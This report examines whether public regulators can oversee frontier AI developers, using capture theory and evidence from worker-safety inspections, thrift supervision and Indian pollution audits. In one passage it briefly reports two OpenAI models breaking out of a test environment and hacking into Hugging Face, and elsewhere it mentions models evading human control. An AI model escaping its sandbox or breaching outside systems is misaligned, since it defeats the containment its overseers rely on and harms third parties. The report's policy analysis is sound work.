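# Can Public Regulators Oversee Frontier AI Developers? Evidence from Finance, Infrastructure and Other Industries

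## What is public oversight of frontier AI developers, and why is its feasibility doubted?

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Public oversight is the power of a public body to learn what such a company does, judge its conduct, and make it change. Governments have long overseen banks, airlines, drug makers and nuclear plants, but they have only begun to oversee AI. Many people, including some strong supporters of oversight, doubt that they can.

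In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as those that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They gave three reasons for regulating the developers in particular: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, a developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use, and models spread quickly through open release, imitation and theft.

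### The gap between developer and regulator

Money is the easiest part of the gap to measure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the filing for its share sale in October 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion on hand, and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz traces the loss to accounting, since a rise in the company's stock forced it to revalue notes it had issued. The company's cash flow for the first half of the year was positive.

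The American government's office for testing frontier AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration has since renamed. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation from the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists the office's budget as $11.0 million in June 2026, with $28.0 million requested for the next fiscal year. Anthropic's cash is about 12,000 times the $11.0 million budget.

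No regulator needs to be as rich as the firms it watches, so that ratio proves less than it seems to. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, makes a more useful comparison between the centre's budget and the $2.1 billion that the US Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Drug companies are rich too. Legislators chose the difference in funding between the two agencies and could change it.

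European governments have spent more. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The European Union's AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a European Commission reply to a member of parliament, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

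Economists speak of information asymmetry when a firm knows things about its costs, risks or conduct that the regulator does not. An AI developer knows what its unreleased models can do, and outsiders mostly learn this when the company tells them. But even the developer's knowledge is incomplete. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that researchers do not fully, and arguably do not even mostly, understand how these systems work or how to control them. A bank examiner can ask for a bank's "value at risk", an estimate of how much it could lose in a bad period, and a nuclear inspector can ask how often engineers expect an accident to damage the reactor core. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* points out that AI has no agreed measure of this kind. An AI regulator could therefore read all of a company's files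 and still not know whether a model was safe.

### What oversight requires and the forms it takes

A public body that oversees a firm has to see what the firm is doing, through reports, inspections, tests or whistleblowers. It has to judge what it sees, which takes a standard and staff who can apply it. It also has to be able to compel a change, with a fine, an order or the loss of a licence. Anderljung and colleagues call for much the same things: visibility into development, safety standards, and ways to ensure that developers comply.

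CAISI lacks the last item. Transformer credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The supervision essay calls officials in this position "well-informed spectators". In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI had apparently run its own tests only days earlier, but they seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

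The EU's difficulty is more a shortage of staff than of legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models, and firms that refuse can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) drew attention to how few people would use those powers.

Oversight takes four main forms. Fixed rules state in advance what is forbidden, and officials punish breaches, as with a speed limit. Approval before sale requires a firm to get permission first, as a drug company must for a new medicine. Supervision gives officials, such as bank examiners, continuing access to a firm's private information and discretion over how to act on it. In a third-party audit, a body independent of both the firm and the regulator checks the firm's claims, as an outside accountant checks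 a charity's books.

Each approach has a weakness when the product is a frontier model. Fixed rules become outdated. Ball gives the example of the legal thresholds that decide which models count as "frontier". Lawmakers wrote several of these before developers learned to improve models through heavy training in reasoning after the initial training run, and the thresholds would have missed the new models, which were plainly at the frontier. Approval before sale concentrates scrutiny on the launch, but according to the supervision essay, the most serious future risks are likely to arise earlier, when a company uses its best unreleased models for its own research. Supervision handles both problems better but depends heavily on the quality and independence of the supervisors. Audit can bring in skill that the state lacks, but it raises the question of who chooses and pays the auditor.

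Regulation of air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking combines licences with regular reporting and safety rules, as Anderljung and colleagues note. A leading proposal for AI, Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, would base supervision on a kind of licence. The law would forbid a company to train a model using more than a set amount of computing power unless it submitted to supervision.

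### Who doubts it, and who does not

People at both ends of politics believe that rich firms will always get the better of their regulators. Ball argues this from public choice economics, which treats an agency as a set of people with their own incentives. Officials who deal every day with firms that know more than they do find it hard not to defer to the firms' experts, especially where measuring the risk is technically hard. Even without bribery, the result is regulatory capture, in which a regulator steadily leans towards the interests of the firms it regulates and away from the public's.

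Ball worries at least as much about pressure from other industries. Lawyers, hospitals, universities and media companies stand to lose business to AI, and a single powerful agency would give them a place to lobby for slowing it down. He also expects Congress to underfund any such agency. The bureau that enforces American export controls on AI chips has bipartisan support, yet in 2025 it lacked the money and computer systems to do the job properly.

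Kornbluh, a critic of corporate power who wants far stricter control of the companies, accepts much of this diagnosis. She argues that the American system of expert agencies was already suffering from industry capture and slow procedure before the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the heads of most of them at will. Unlike Ball, she would have Congress write specific duties and deadlines into law, with default rules that take effect when an agency misses a deadline, and let citizens and state attorneys general sue. She distrusts agency discretion, while Ball objects to government having a monopoly on regulation.

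Neither of them shows that firms always capture their regulators. Ball describes his political argument as "theoretical and structural". His most concrete case, the export-control bureau, is an example of an under-resourced agency, but that does not establish that firms had captured it.

Others answer that governments have faced this imbalance before and coped. Wills writes that supervision is well established in aviation safety, nuclear power, food and drugs, and environmental protection, all fields where private firms have more expertise than the state. He concedes that supervisors can grow too deferential, particularly when firms can offer much higher salaries. But in his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he argues that supervisors often use their considerable power effectively. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) want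 Britain to set up a flexible regulator that applies broad principles to the most advanced AI development.

The supervision essay, which is on Wills's side, concedes that wide use of a method does not show that it works. Nuclear power and finance may have close supervision because disasters made it politically necessary, regardless of how well it works. The essay also grants that supervision tends to make regulatory capture worse, since supervisors have wide discretion and use much of it in private. It answers most other objections by comparing supervision with occasional inspection. If a company can hide things from officials who have permanent access, it can hide them more easily from an inspector who visits once a year.

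A third camp would give much of the work of oversight to private bodies. Ball proposes that government authorise and oversee several competing certifiers. Developers would choose whether to sign up with one, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. He expects private bodies to adopt new technology faster than an agency would and to attract charitable funding, and he expects companies to trust them with commercial secrets. Anderljung and colleagues regard voluntary certification as a useful first step that will probably not be enough alone.

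The hybrid scheme does not fully solve the problem of skill, because someone in government still has to tell a rigorous certifier from a lax one. Ball also weakens the strongest version of his own case by noting that the British and American testing institutes have, by most accounts, hired able experts. For that reason, he leaves recruitment off his list of problems peculiar to government.

### Why a regulator's record is hard to read

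People in all these camps appeal to the history of other industries, but that history is easy to misread because the failures of oversight are more visible than its successes. If ten of a country's banks would fail in a decade without examiners, and only four fail with them, the public sees four collapses, each followed by an inquiry into the warnings that examiners missed. Nobody holds an inquiry into the six banks that survived. Confidentiality adds to this bias. Supervisors win firms' cooperation partly by promising to keep what they learn private, so when an examiner talks a bank out of a reckless plan, both have reason to say nothing.

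Years without a disaster are also weak evidence that oversight works, because they may instead reflect careful firms or luck. Where disasters come decades apart, an official can go a whole career without one by luck alone. The harm done by overly strict oversight is just as hard to see, because a useful product that a firm abandoned leaves little trace.

The right way to judge oversight is to compare an industry with the same industry under less oversight. Comparing a closely regulated industry with a lightly regulated one is misleading because governments send more inspectors to dangerous industries, which can have more accidents even if oversight works. Better evidence comes from comparing the same firms before and after a rule change, similar firms under different regulators, or sites that inspectors happened to visit with sites they happened to miss.

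Many important episodes offer no such comparison. For those, the fairest test of a regulator is whether it knew in time, could act, and did act. Knowing in time means that officials received the information early enough to matter and understood it. Being able to act requires legal power and the practical means to use it.

The test helps distinguish between rival explanations of regulatory failure. If the state lacks skill or access, regulators should mostly fail to learn of problems. If the cause is capture, there should be many cases in which officials knew of a problem and had the power to act but did not. The distinction is imperfect, because a captured official can also choose not to look.

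An incident from July 2026, which the AI Office did not know about in time, shows how the test works. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, that Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

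The AI Office could also have done little in July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that the Office's enforcement powers began only in August. It also reported that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the breach. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. The Office's conduct in July is therefore almost no evidence of whether it would stand up to a rich company, because it had neither the warning nor the powers it needed to act.

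## How can a rich firm get the better of its regulator?

A regulator can have the warning and the powers that the AI Office lacked in July 2026 and still end up serving the interests of the firm it oversees. The firm can bribe officials, but scholars of regulation have paid more attention to methods that involve no crime, some of which can work even when officials act in good faith.

### Small losses and large gains

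The best-known account is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Until then, economists had mostly assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. Stigler reasoned that industries seek regulation because the state can do things for a firm that no market can, such as keeping out competitors by law.

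One of Stigler's main examples was the American quota on imported oil, which he estimated cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, or $25 for each of about 200 million Americans. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, let alone organise against the quota, but the refiners had a strong reason to organise for it. He thought $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased them just as well, but they preferred the quota because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner that entered the business.

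Elections do little to correct the imbalance. Voters choose rarely, and on hundreds of issues at once. A legislator who turns down ten large industries makes ten well-funded opponents, while the voters who benefit barely notice. Industries also give the parties votes and resources, including campaign contributions, help with fundraising and jobs for party workers.

Stigler tested the idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These factors explained half of the variation between states in the limit for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His tests on when states began to license barbers, dentists and other occupations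 gave even weaker results, which he admitted were "not robust".

The idea of "regulatory capture" is now closely tied to Stigler's name, although he never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on his article. An essay in ProMarket, published for the article's fiftieth anniversary, rejects his main claim that industries generally acquire their regulation. It argues that it nearly always matters whether officials believe a rule will do good, so researchers should study what information officials receive and why they find it credible.

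### What only the firm knows

The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole built their theory around the information a regulator lacks. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) explains this work, for which Tirole won the Nobel prize in economics. In the basic model, a regulator can see what a firm spends, but not how cheaply the firm could have done the job or how hard it tried.

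Suppose a town needs a water service that only one firm can provide. The firm's true cost is either 100 or 140, equally likely, and only the firm knows which. If the town offers 100, it gets no water half the time. If it offers 140, it always gets water, but a low-cost firm makes a profit of 40, so the firm's expected gain is 20. Economists call this gain an information rent, because the firm earns it by knowing something the town does not. Asking the firm its cost doesn't help, since a low-cost firm will also answer 140.

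The town could instead audit the accounts and repay whatever the firm spent. That removes the rent, but also the firm's reason to economise. Suppose the managers could cut costs by 10, but would want to be paid at least 4 for the effort. At a fixed price the firm keeps the 10, so they make the effort. Under reimbursement they gain nothing from it, so they don't, and a net saving of 6 is lost.

Laffont and Tirole's answer is to let the firm choose from a menu of contracts. Here the town could offer either a fixed price of 100 or full reimbursement. A low-cost firm takes the fixed price, because it can cut its cost to 90 and come out ahead. A high-cost firm cannot cover its costs at 100, so it takes reimbursement. The town now pays 120 on average instead of 140. In exchange, it gives up the savings that a high-cost firm would have made at a fixed price. Those savings are worth 6, but the firm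 is high-cost only half the time, so the average loss is 3. The high-cost firm's slack is thus part of a good bargain for the town, though an outsider who saw it might conclude that the town was regulating badly.

American telephone regulation seems to show the same trade-off. Companies under price caps charged lower rates on average and reported higher profits than companies whose prices followed their costs. The Academy warns that the comparison may mislead, since efficient firms have more reason to choose a price cap.

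The menu works less well when the regulator and the firm will contract again. A firm that accepts the fixed price reveals that its costs are low, and the regulator will be tempted to cut the price next time. The firm foresees this and hides its low costs from the start. Laffont and Tirole proved that a regulator that cannot commit to its future conduct cannot design a first contract that gets every type of firm to reveal its costs.

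*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) adds a legislature that relies on an agency for information. Suppose the agency sometimes finds proof of the water firm's cost. Proof that the cost is 140 does the firm no harm, but proof that it is 100 would lose the firm its rent of 40. The firm would therefore pay up to 40 in favours, such as a lucrative job for an official later on, to keep the agency from reporting it. The legislature can reward officials for what they uncover by more than the firm would pay, or it can shrink the rent, for instance by reimbursing more of the firm's actual costs and accepting some waste. A firm's secrets therefore give it a reason to corrupt the regulator as well as a way to mislead it.

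### Hidden risk in place of hidden cost

Safety regulators face a version of the same problem. Suppose an AI developer's new model is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, and safeguards costing 40 would make a dangerous model safe. Suppose also that only the developer knows which it is. If the developer cares mainly about profit, it will call the model harmless either way. A regulator that always demands safeguards wastes 40 on each harmless model, or an average of 20 per model, while one that takes the developer's word leaves every dangerous model without safeguards. It would be worth spending up to 20 per model on tests that could tell harmless models from dangerous ones.

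The town, however, could have an auditor check the accounts after the work was done to see what it had cost. A safety regulator can't measure risk this way, because a model with a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a disaster this year will usually look just like a safe one at the end of the year.

The closest parallel in Laffont and Tirole's theory concerns quality. A fixed price tempts a firm to save money by cutting quality when buyers cannot judge it in advance and a regulator cannot verify it. Safety is often hard to judge and verify in the same way, so a developer under pressure to cut costs or launch quickly is also tempted to skimp on precautions that nobody outside can check.

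Hidden risk is also harder to deal with because a developer, unlike the water firm, has to run difficult tests to find out how large the risk is. If a bad result brings new duties, the developer has a reason not to run the tests. Repeated dealings with the regulator strengthen that reason, because a developer that reports an alarming result this year may face a stricter rule next year, while a rival that never ran the tests has nothing to report.

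### Too much information and too little skill

Firms can also overwhelm a regulator with information, even if all of it is accurate. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how American rule-making encourages this in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). An agency that proposes a rule must consider the comments it receives, and a court can send the rule back if the agency ignored an important one. The law does little to limit how much anyone may submit. A company can therefore file thousands of pages of technical objections, and officials have to work through them all because any one might later support a lawsuit. Consumer and environmental groups often cannot afford the experts needed to follow the argument, so they drop out and officials hear mostly from one side.

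In *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2013), the political scientist Nolan McCarty examined agencies that know too little about the industries they regulate. An agency can work out for itself what a rule would do in a simple field, but in a complex one it may depend on the industry for its facts and often for its staff. As the field gets more complex and the agency weaker, policy drifts towards what the firms want. This can happen even when officials are loyal to the public, because they can't independently check what the firms tell them.

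*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes AI as a prime example of the problem, because policymakers who know they lack expertise turn for it to the leading companies, which have a stake in the outcome.

Wagner's and McCarty's arguments together suggest that transparency laws forcing developers to publish more help an agency only if it has people who can read and test the material. An agency without them would be overwhelmed by the documents the law required.

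### Shared outlook

Officials can also come to see the world as the industry does. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), the law professor James Kwak used this idea to help explain why American regulators went along with financial deregulation before the 2008 crisis. He thought the banks had both appealed to officials' self-interest and convinced them that deregulation was good for the public.

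Kwak, quoted in ProMarket, said officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they regard as part of their own group, people they think have higher status, and people they know socially. An examiner who went to the same university as a bank's executives, admires their intellect and meets them at parties may give their arguments more weight than a consumer advocate's, and may sincerely believe the executives' arguments are better.

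Cultural capture is hard to prove for the same reason. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak said he "completely" conceded the difficulty, since any regulatory decision has many possible causes and data on officials' social lives are scarce. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 works, found seven different descriptions of it and proposed 33 behavioural signs that researchers could look for. Until someone has tested such signs widely, critics can still offer cultural capture as a plausible explanation for almost any lenient decision.

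### When is it capture?

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), complained that observers had begun to see capture everywhere, blaming it almost as a matter of course after the financial crisis, large oil spills and mine explosions. They set a stricter standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, in terms that others could dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

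Few accusations of capture come with that much evidence. A rule that pleases an industry may also be good for the public, and a disaster may result from an honest mistake. But lobbying often happens in private and intent is hard to document, so some real capture will not meet the standard.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with the regulation scrapped or entirely replaced, and weak if firms have made the regulation worse but it still does more good than having none. They think good design can limit capture, and contributors to their book examine safeguards such as court review and publicly funded consumer advocates. If they are right, evidence that firms have influenced an agency is a reason to ask how much harm the influence does, but does not by itself justify abolishing the agency.

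Capture is also easy to confuse with two other problems, because in all three cases the regulator looks from outside as if it is doing nothing. One is incapacity, when an agency lacks the staff, skill or information to do its job. The other is a weak mandate, when the law does not let the agency act, as with CAISI, the American testing office.

Capture, incapacity and a weak mandate need different remedies, and the wrong one can make matters worse. Limits on hiring from industry may protect an agency from capture, but if the agency lacks expertise, they keep out some of the few people who understand the technology. New powers will fix a weak mandate, but a captured agency may use them to protect the firms it already favours. More money helps with incapacity, but it doesn't give an agency the legal right to enter a firm's premises.

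Firms can also limit a regulator's capacity and mandate on purpose. If an industry persuades legislators to keep an agency small, the agency may fail even though its officials are honest. In that case the capture happened in the legislature, and anyone who looked only at the agency would miss it.

### AI companies' influence on policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful early study of capture in AI policy. It draws on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024 with policy experts. Most were American, and none worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Each saw a table of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy.

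| Channel | How it works | Interviews naming it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or publicising favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Relying on officials' respect for technical or social standing | 7 |
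| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money or favours to politicians | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending more material than officials can assess | 1 |

The interviewees worried most about the ways companies can shape what officials think. One former staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics. But nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance, and only one raised Wagner's problem of overload. No rules for general-purpose AI were yet in force in the United States or Europe, so companies had few enforcement officials to win over and few rules on which to submit masses of comments.

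The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. Showing people a list may also have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues caution against claiming that they had.

Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the danger Stigler stressed, that established companies would use regulation against competitors, and one of them thought it irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another interviewee said Facebook let advertisers target housing adverts by race for years because enforcement officials did not understand what was happening. Wei and colleagues present this as a warning about what capture of AI policy could look like, but the problem the interviewee described was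 the officials' lack of understanding.

According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. Companies that supported regulation in public were often much less supportive in private.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues have since studied the industry's methods more broadly in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). According to the University of Edinburgh's summary, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they found lobbying, large political donations, jobs for former policymakers, and retaliation against whistleblowers, researchers and lawmakers. The most common message was that regulation stifles innovation. This is good evidence that companies are trying to influence policy, but Carpenter and Moss's standard would require more evidence to show that they had succeeded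 at the public's expense.

Campaign money became important after Wei's interviews. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had promised to fund candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided" regulation. In August 2025 it joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in backing Leading the Future, a campaign group that started with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Stigler's theory works best where an industry wants one thing, so it fits the AI companies less well because they disagreed about regulation.

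Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 elections, that pro-safety groups did well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. It also thought that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the results are only weak evidence that voters rejected the industry's position. They do show that heavy spending can fail to win an election. Stigler would have expected the money to have more influence on questions that voters rarely follow, such as how a new law defines a dangerous model or how many people an agency may hire to test one.

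## Do inspection and supervision measurably change what firms do?

Economists have studied workplaces, factories and banks where a lottery or an administrative accident decided which firms officials watched more closely. Closer oversight usually reduced harm or risk, which suggests that rich firms do not always get the better of their regulators. The size of the reduction depended on where the inspectors looked and who paid them.

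### More attention, less harm

From 1996 to 2006 California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 eligible firms the agency had not chosen, matching each pair by industry, region and, as closely as possible, number of employees. Inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, and there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years.

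Without the lottery, these effects would have been hard to measure. Inspectors often go where there has just been an accident, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly credit the inspection for that fall. Levine (2012) described the opposite error in testimony to Congress: inspectors often make a firm keep fuller records, so its recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if its real injuries drop. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the federal safety agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. The researchers avoided this problem by using workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' injury logs.

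Inspections did no detectable harm to the businesses. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The plausible range for the effect on employment ran from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%, which rules out all but a very small loss of jobs. The estimate for sales was much less precise, ranging from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

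The firms in the study averaged only 34 workers, and a single state agency inspected them. The method also could not measure how the mere possibility of inspection affects firms' behavior. If that possibility makes uninspected firms more careful, comparing them with inspected firms understates the agency's effect.

After a regional office moved in 1983, the American thrifts it supervised had almost no prospect of a visit from a supervisor. Thrifts, also called savings and loan associations, mostly made home loans. The office covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, and it moved from Little Rock to Dallas that September, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 quit rather than move. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they split almost 500 thrifts between them. A few years later, a supervisor normally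 handled three thrifts at most. The office's president had warned before the move that supervisors' skills were "not routinely available in any job market", and a federal drive to cut staff then slowed the rehiring.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared federally chartered thrifts in the region with those elsewhere, which had to follow the same rules. After the move, the region's thrifts put an extra 3.5% to 5% of their assets, on average, into risky property investments, and by the end of 1985 the gap was over 7%. They also grew 15% to 21% faster than thrifts elsewhere.

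The unsupervised thrifts' capital, the cushion that absorbs a lender's losses, fell by about 1% of assets when items such as goodwill and deferred losses are excluded. Across the industry, capital measured this way averaged less than 1% of assets by the mid-1980s. The unsupervised thrifts' reported capital rose slightly as a share of assets compared with other thrifts, because they had padded it with the excluded items.

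At the start of 1986, the national board that oversaw thrifts brought in 250 staff from other regions for six weeks of intensive examinations, and the build-up of extra risk stopped. That timing makes it hard to attribute the risky lending to other causes, such as the Texan oil and property boom. Kandrac and Schlusche also found the same pattern when they compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, neither of which produced much oil. Commercial banks in the region, which had different supervisors, showed no such change.

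Kandrac and Schlusche estimated that the extra risk caused about 24 more thrifts to fail and cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion. They call the calculation naive, but it gives a rough count of the failures supervisors would have prevented. Each failure also cost more than failures elsewhere, by about 30% of the thrift's assets, partly because insolvent thrifts stayed open longer.

The thrifts were unusual because they had very little capital to lose, the government insured their deposits, and Congress had just allowed them into kinds of lending that most of their managers did not understand. The region had also lost almost all its supervisors at once. The episode is good evidence that some supervision is better than almost none, but it doesn't show how much a regulator gains by adding staff to a team that already works.

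Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, came closer to that question by using records of how American bank supervisors spend their time. The largest banks in each supervisory district get more hours than their size, complexity and risk would explain. A bank that ranks among the largest in one district might not in another, so the researchers matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower. The banks that got more attention held safer loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns. They grew as fast and were as profitable as the others, but their shareholders earned lower returns, in proportion to the lower risk, according to an earlier summary of the research (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016).

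Matching is weaker evidence than a lottery, because a district's leading banks may differ from their matches in ways the records don't show. All three researchers also worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which itself supervises banks. But their finding is consistent with other work. In an earlier draft of the thrift paper, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) describe a study of the opening and closing of supervisors' field offices. It found that banks farther from their supervisor borrowed more heavily and were more likely to fail. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, cites several more studies with similar findings, including some based on changes in the size threshold for certain bank reviews.

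### Where inspectors look

More inspections do not always help much. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the pollution control board oversees about 20,000 plants and has far too few inspectors to visit them all properly. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the board on an experiment involving 960 of the more polluting plants, 481 of which were randomly chosen for extra inspections. According to the research centre J-PAL, each chosen plant was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a two-thirds chance of another in each later quarter. This more than doubled the number of inspections, but the plants complied only slightly better than before.

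The reason seems to be that the board was already good at choosing which plants to inspect. When it chose for itself, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. Duflo and colleagues used a model of the board's choices to estimate that an inspection it chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one. That ratio comes from simulations, so it is less certain than the experimental result. But the board's knowledge was still poor, and they concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

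In Gujarat, officials mostly used this kind of discretion to pursue the worst polluters, although critics of supervision distrust it. A rule requiring equal treatment of every plant would have prevented some favouritism, if there was any, but it would also have wasted many of the visits.

Random inspections did work in California, but Cal/OSHA had chosen workplaces at random from industries it already knew to be dangerous. Penalties probably matter too. The board in Gujarat threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a pollution limit by less than half, and in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. A random visit was therefore likely to find a moderate offender that had little to fear. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection in the group with extra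 visits cost a plant about half as much as one in the comparison group.

The thrift episode may also partly reflect a loss of supervisory discretion. Thrift examiners, many of whom stayed through the move, checked the books for technical breaches of the rules. The supervisors who left could judge whether a loan was sound and press a thrift's directors to change course. But the number of examinations also fell by 28%, and *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) treats the two losses together. Nobody can tell from this case how much of the damage came from losing judgement rather than routine checks.

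### Whom the checker answers to

Gujarat also requires its more polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The state's High Court created the system in 1996 because it thought government inspections were failing. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

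To check the auditors' readings, the researchers sent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the engineers put the figure at 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as within the limit.

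The law already had safeguards against this. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licences for false reports. But the board hardly used the reports because it assumed they were unreliable, so auditors had little reason to fear being caught.

The experiment covered 473 plants and changed the audit system for about half of them. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund, at a fixed rate high enough to cover the work. Engineers rechecked a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the researchers paid more to auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers'. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. Dishonest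 reporting under the old system therefore came at least partly from the terms on which plants hired auditors, so replacing bad auditors would not have been enough.

Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the board saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The average also depends a good deal on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had long records of heavy pollution.

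The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. The clearest evidence on any single change is that auditors' reported pollution levels jumped when the accuracy bonus began. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

India's environment ministry issued national audit rules in August 2025 that provide for random assignment of auditors (Policy Circle, *Environment Audit Rules 2025*). Duflo and colleagues' reasoning implies that random assignment will achieve little if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique published by Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could also undermine the auditors' credibility.

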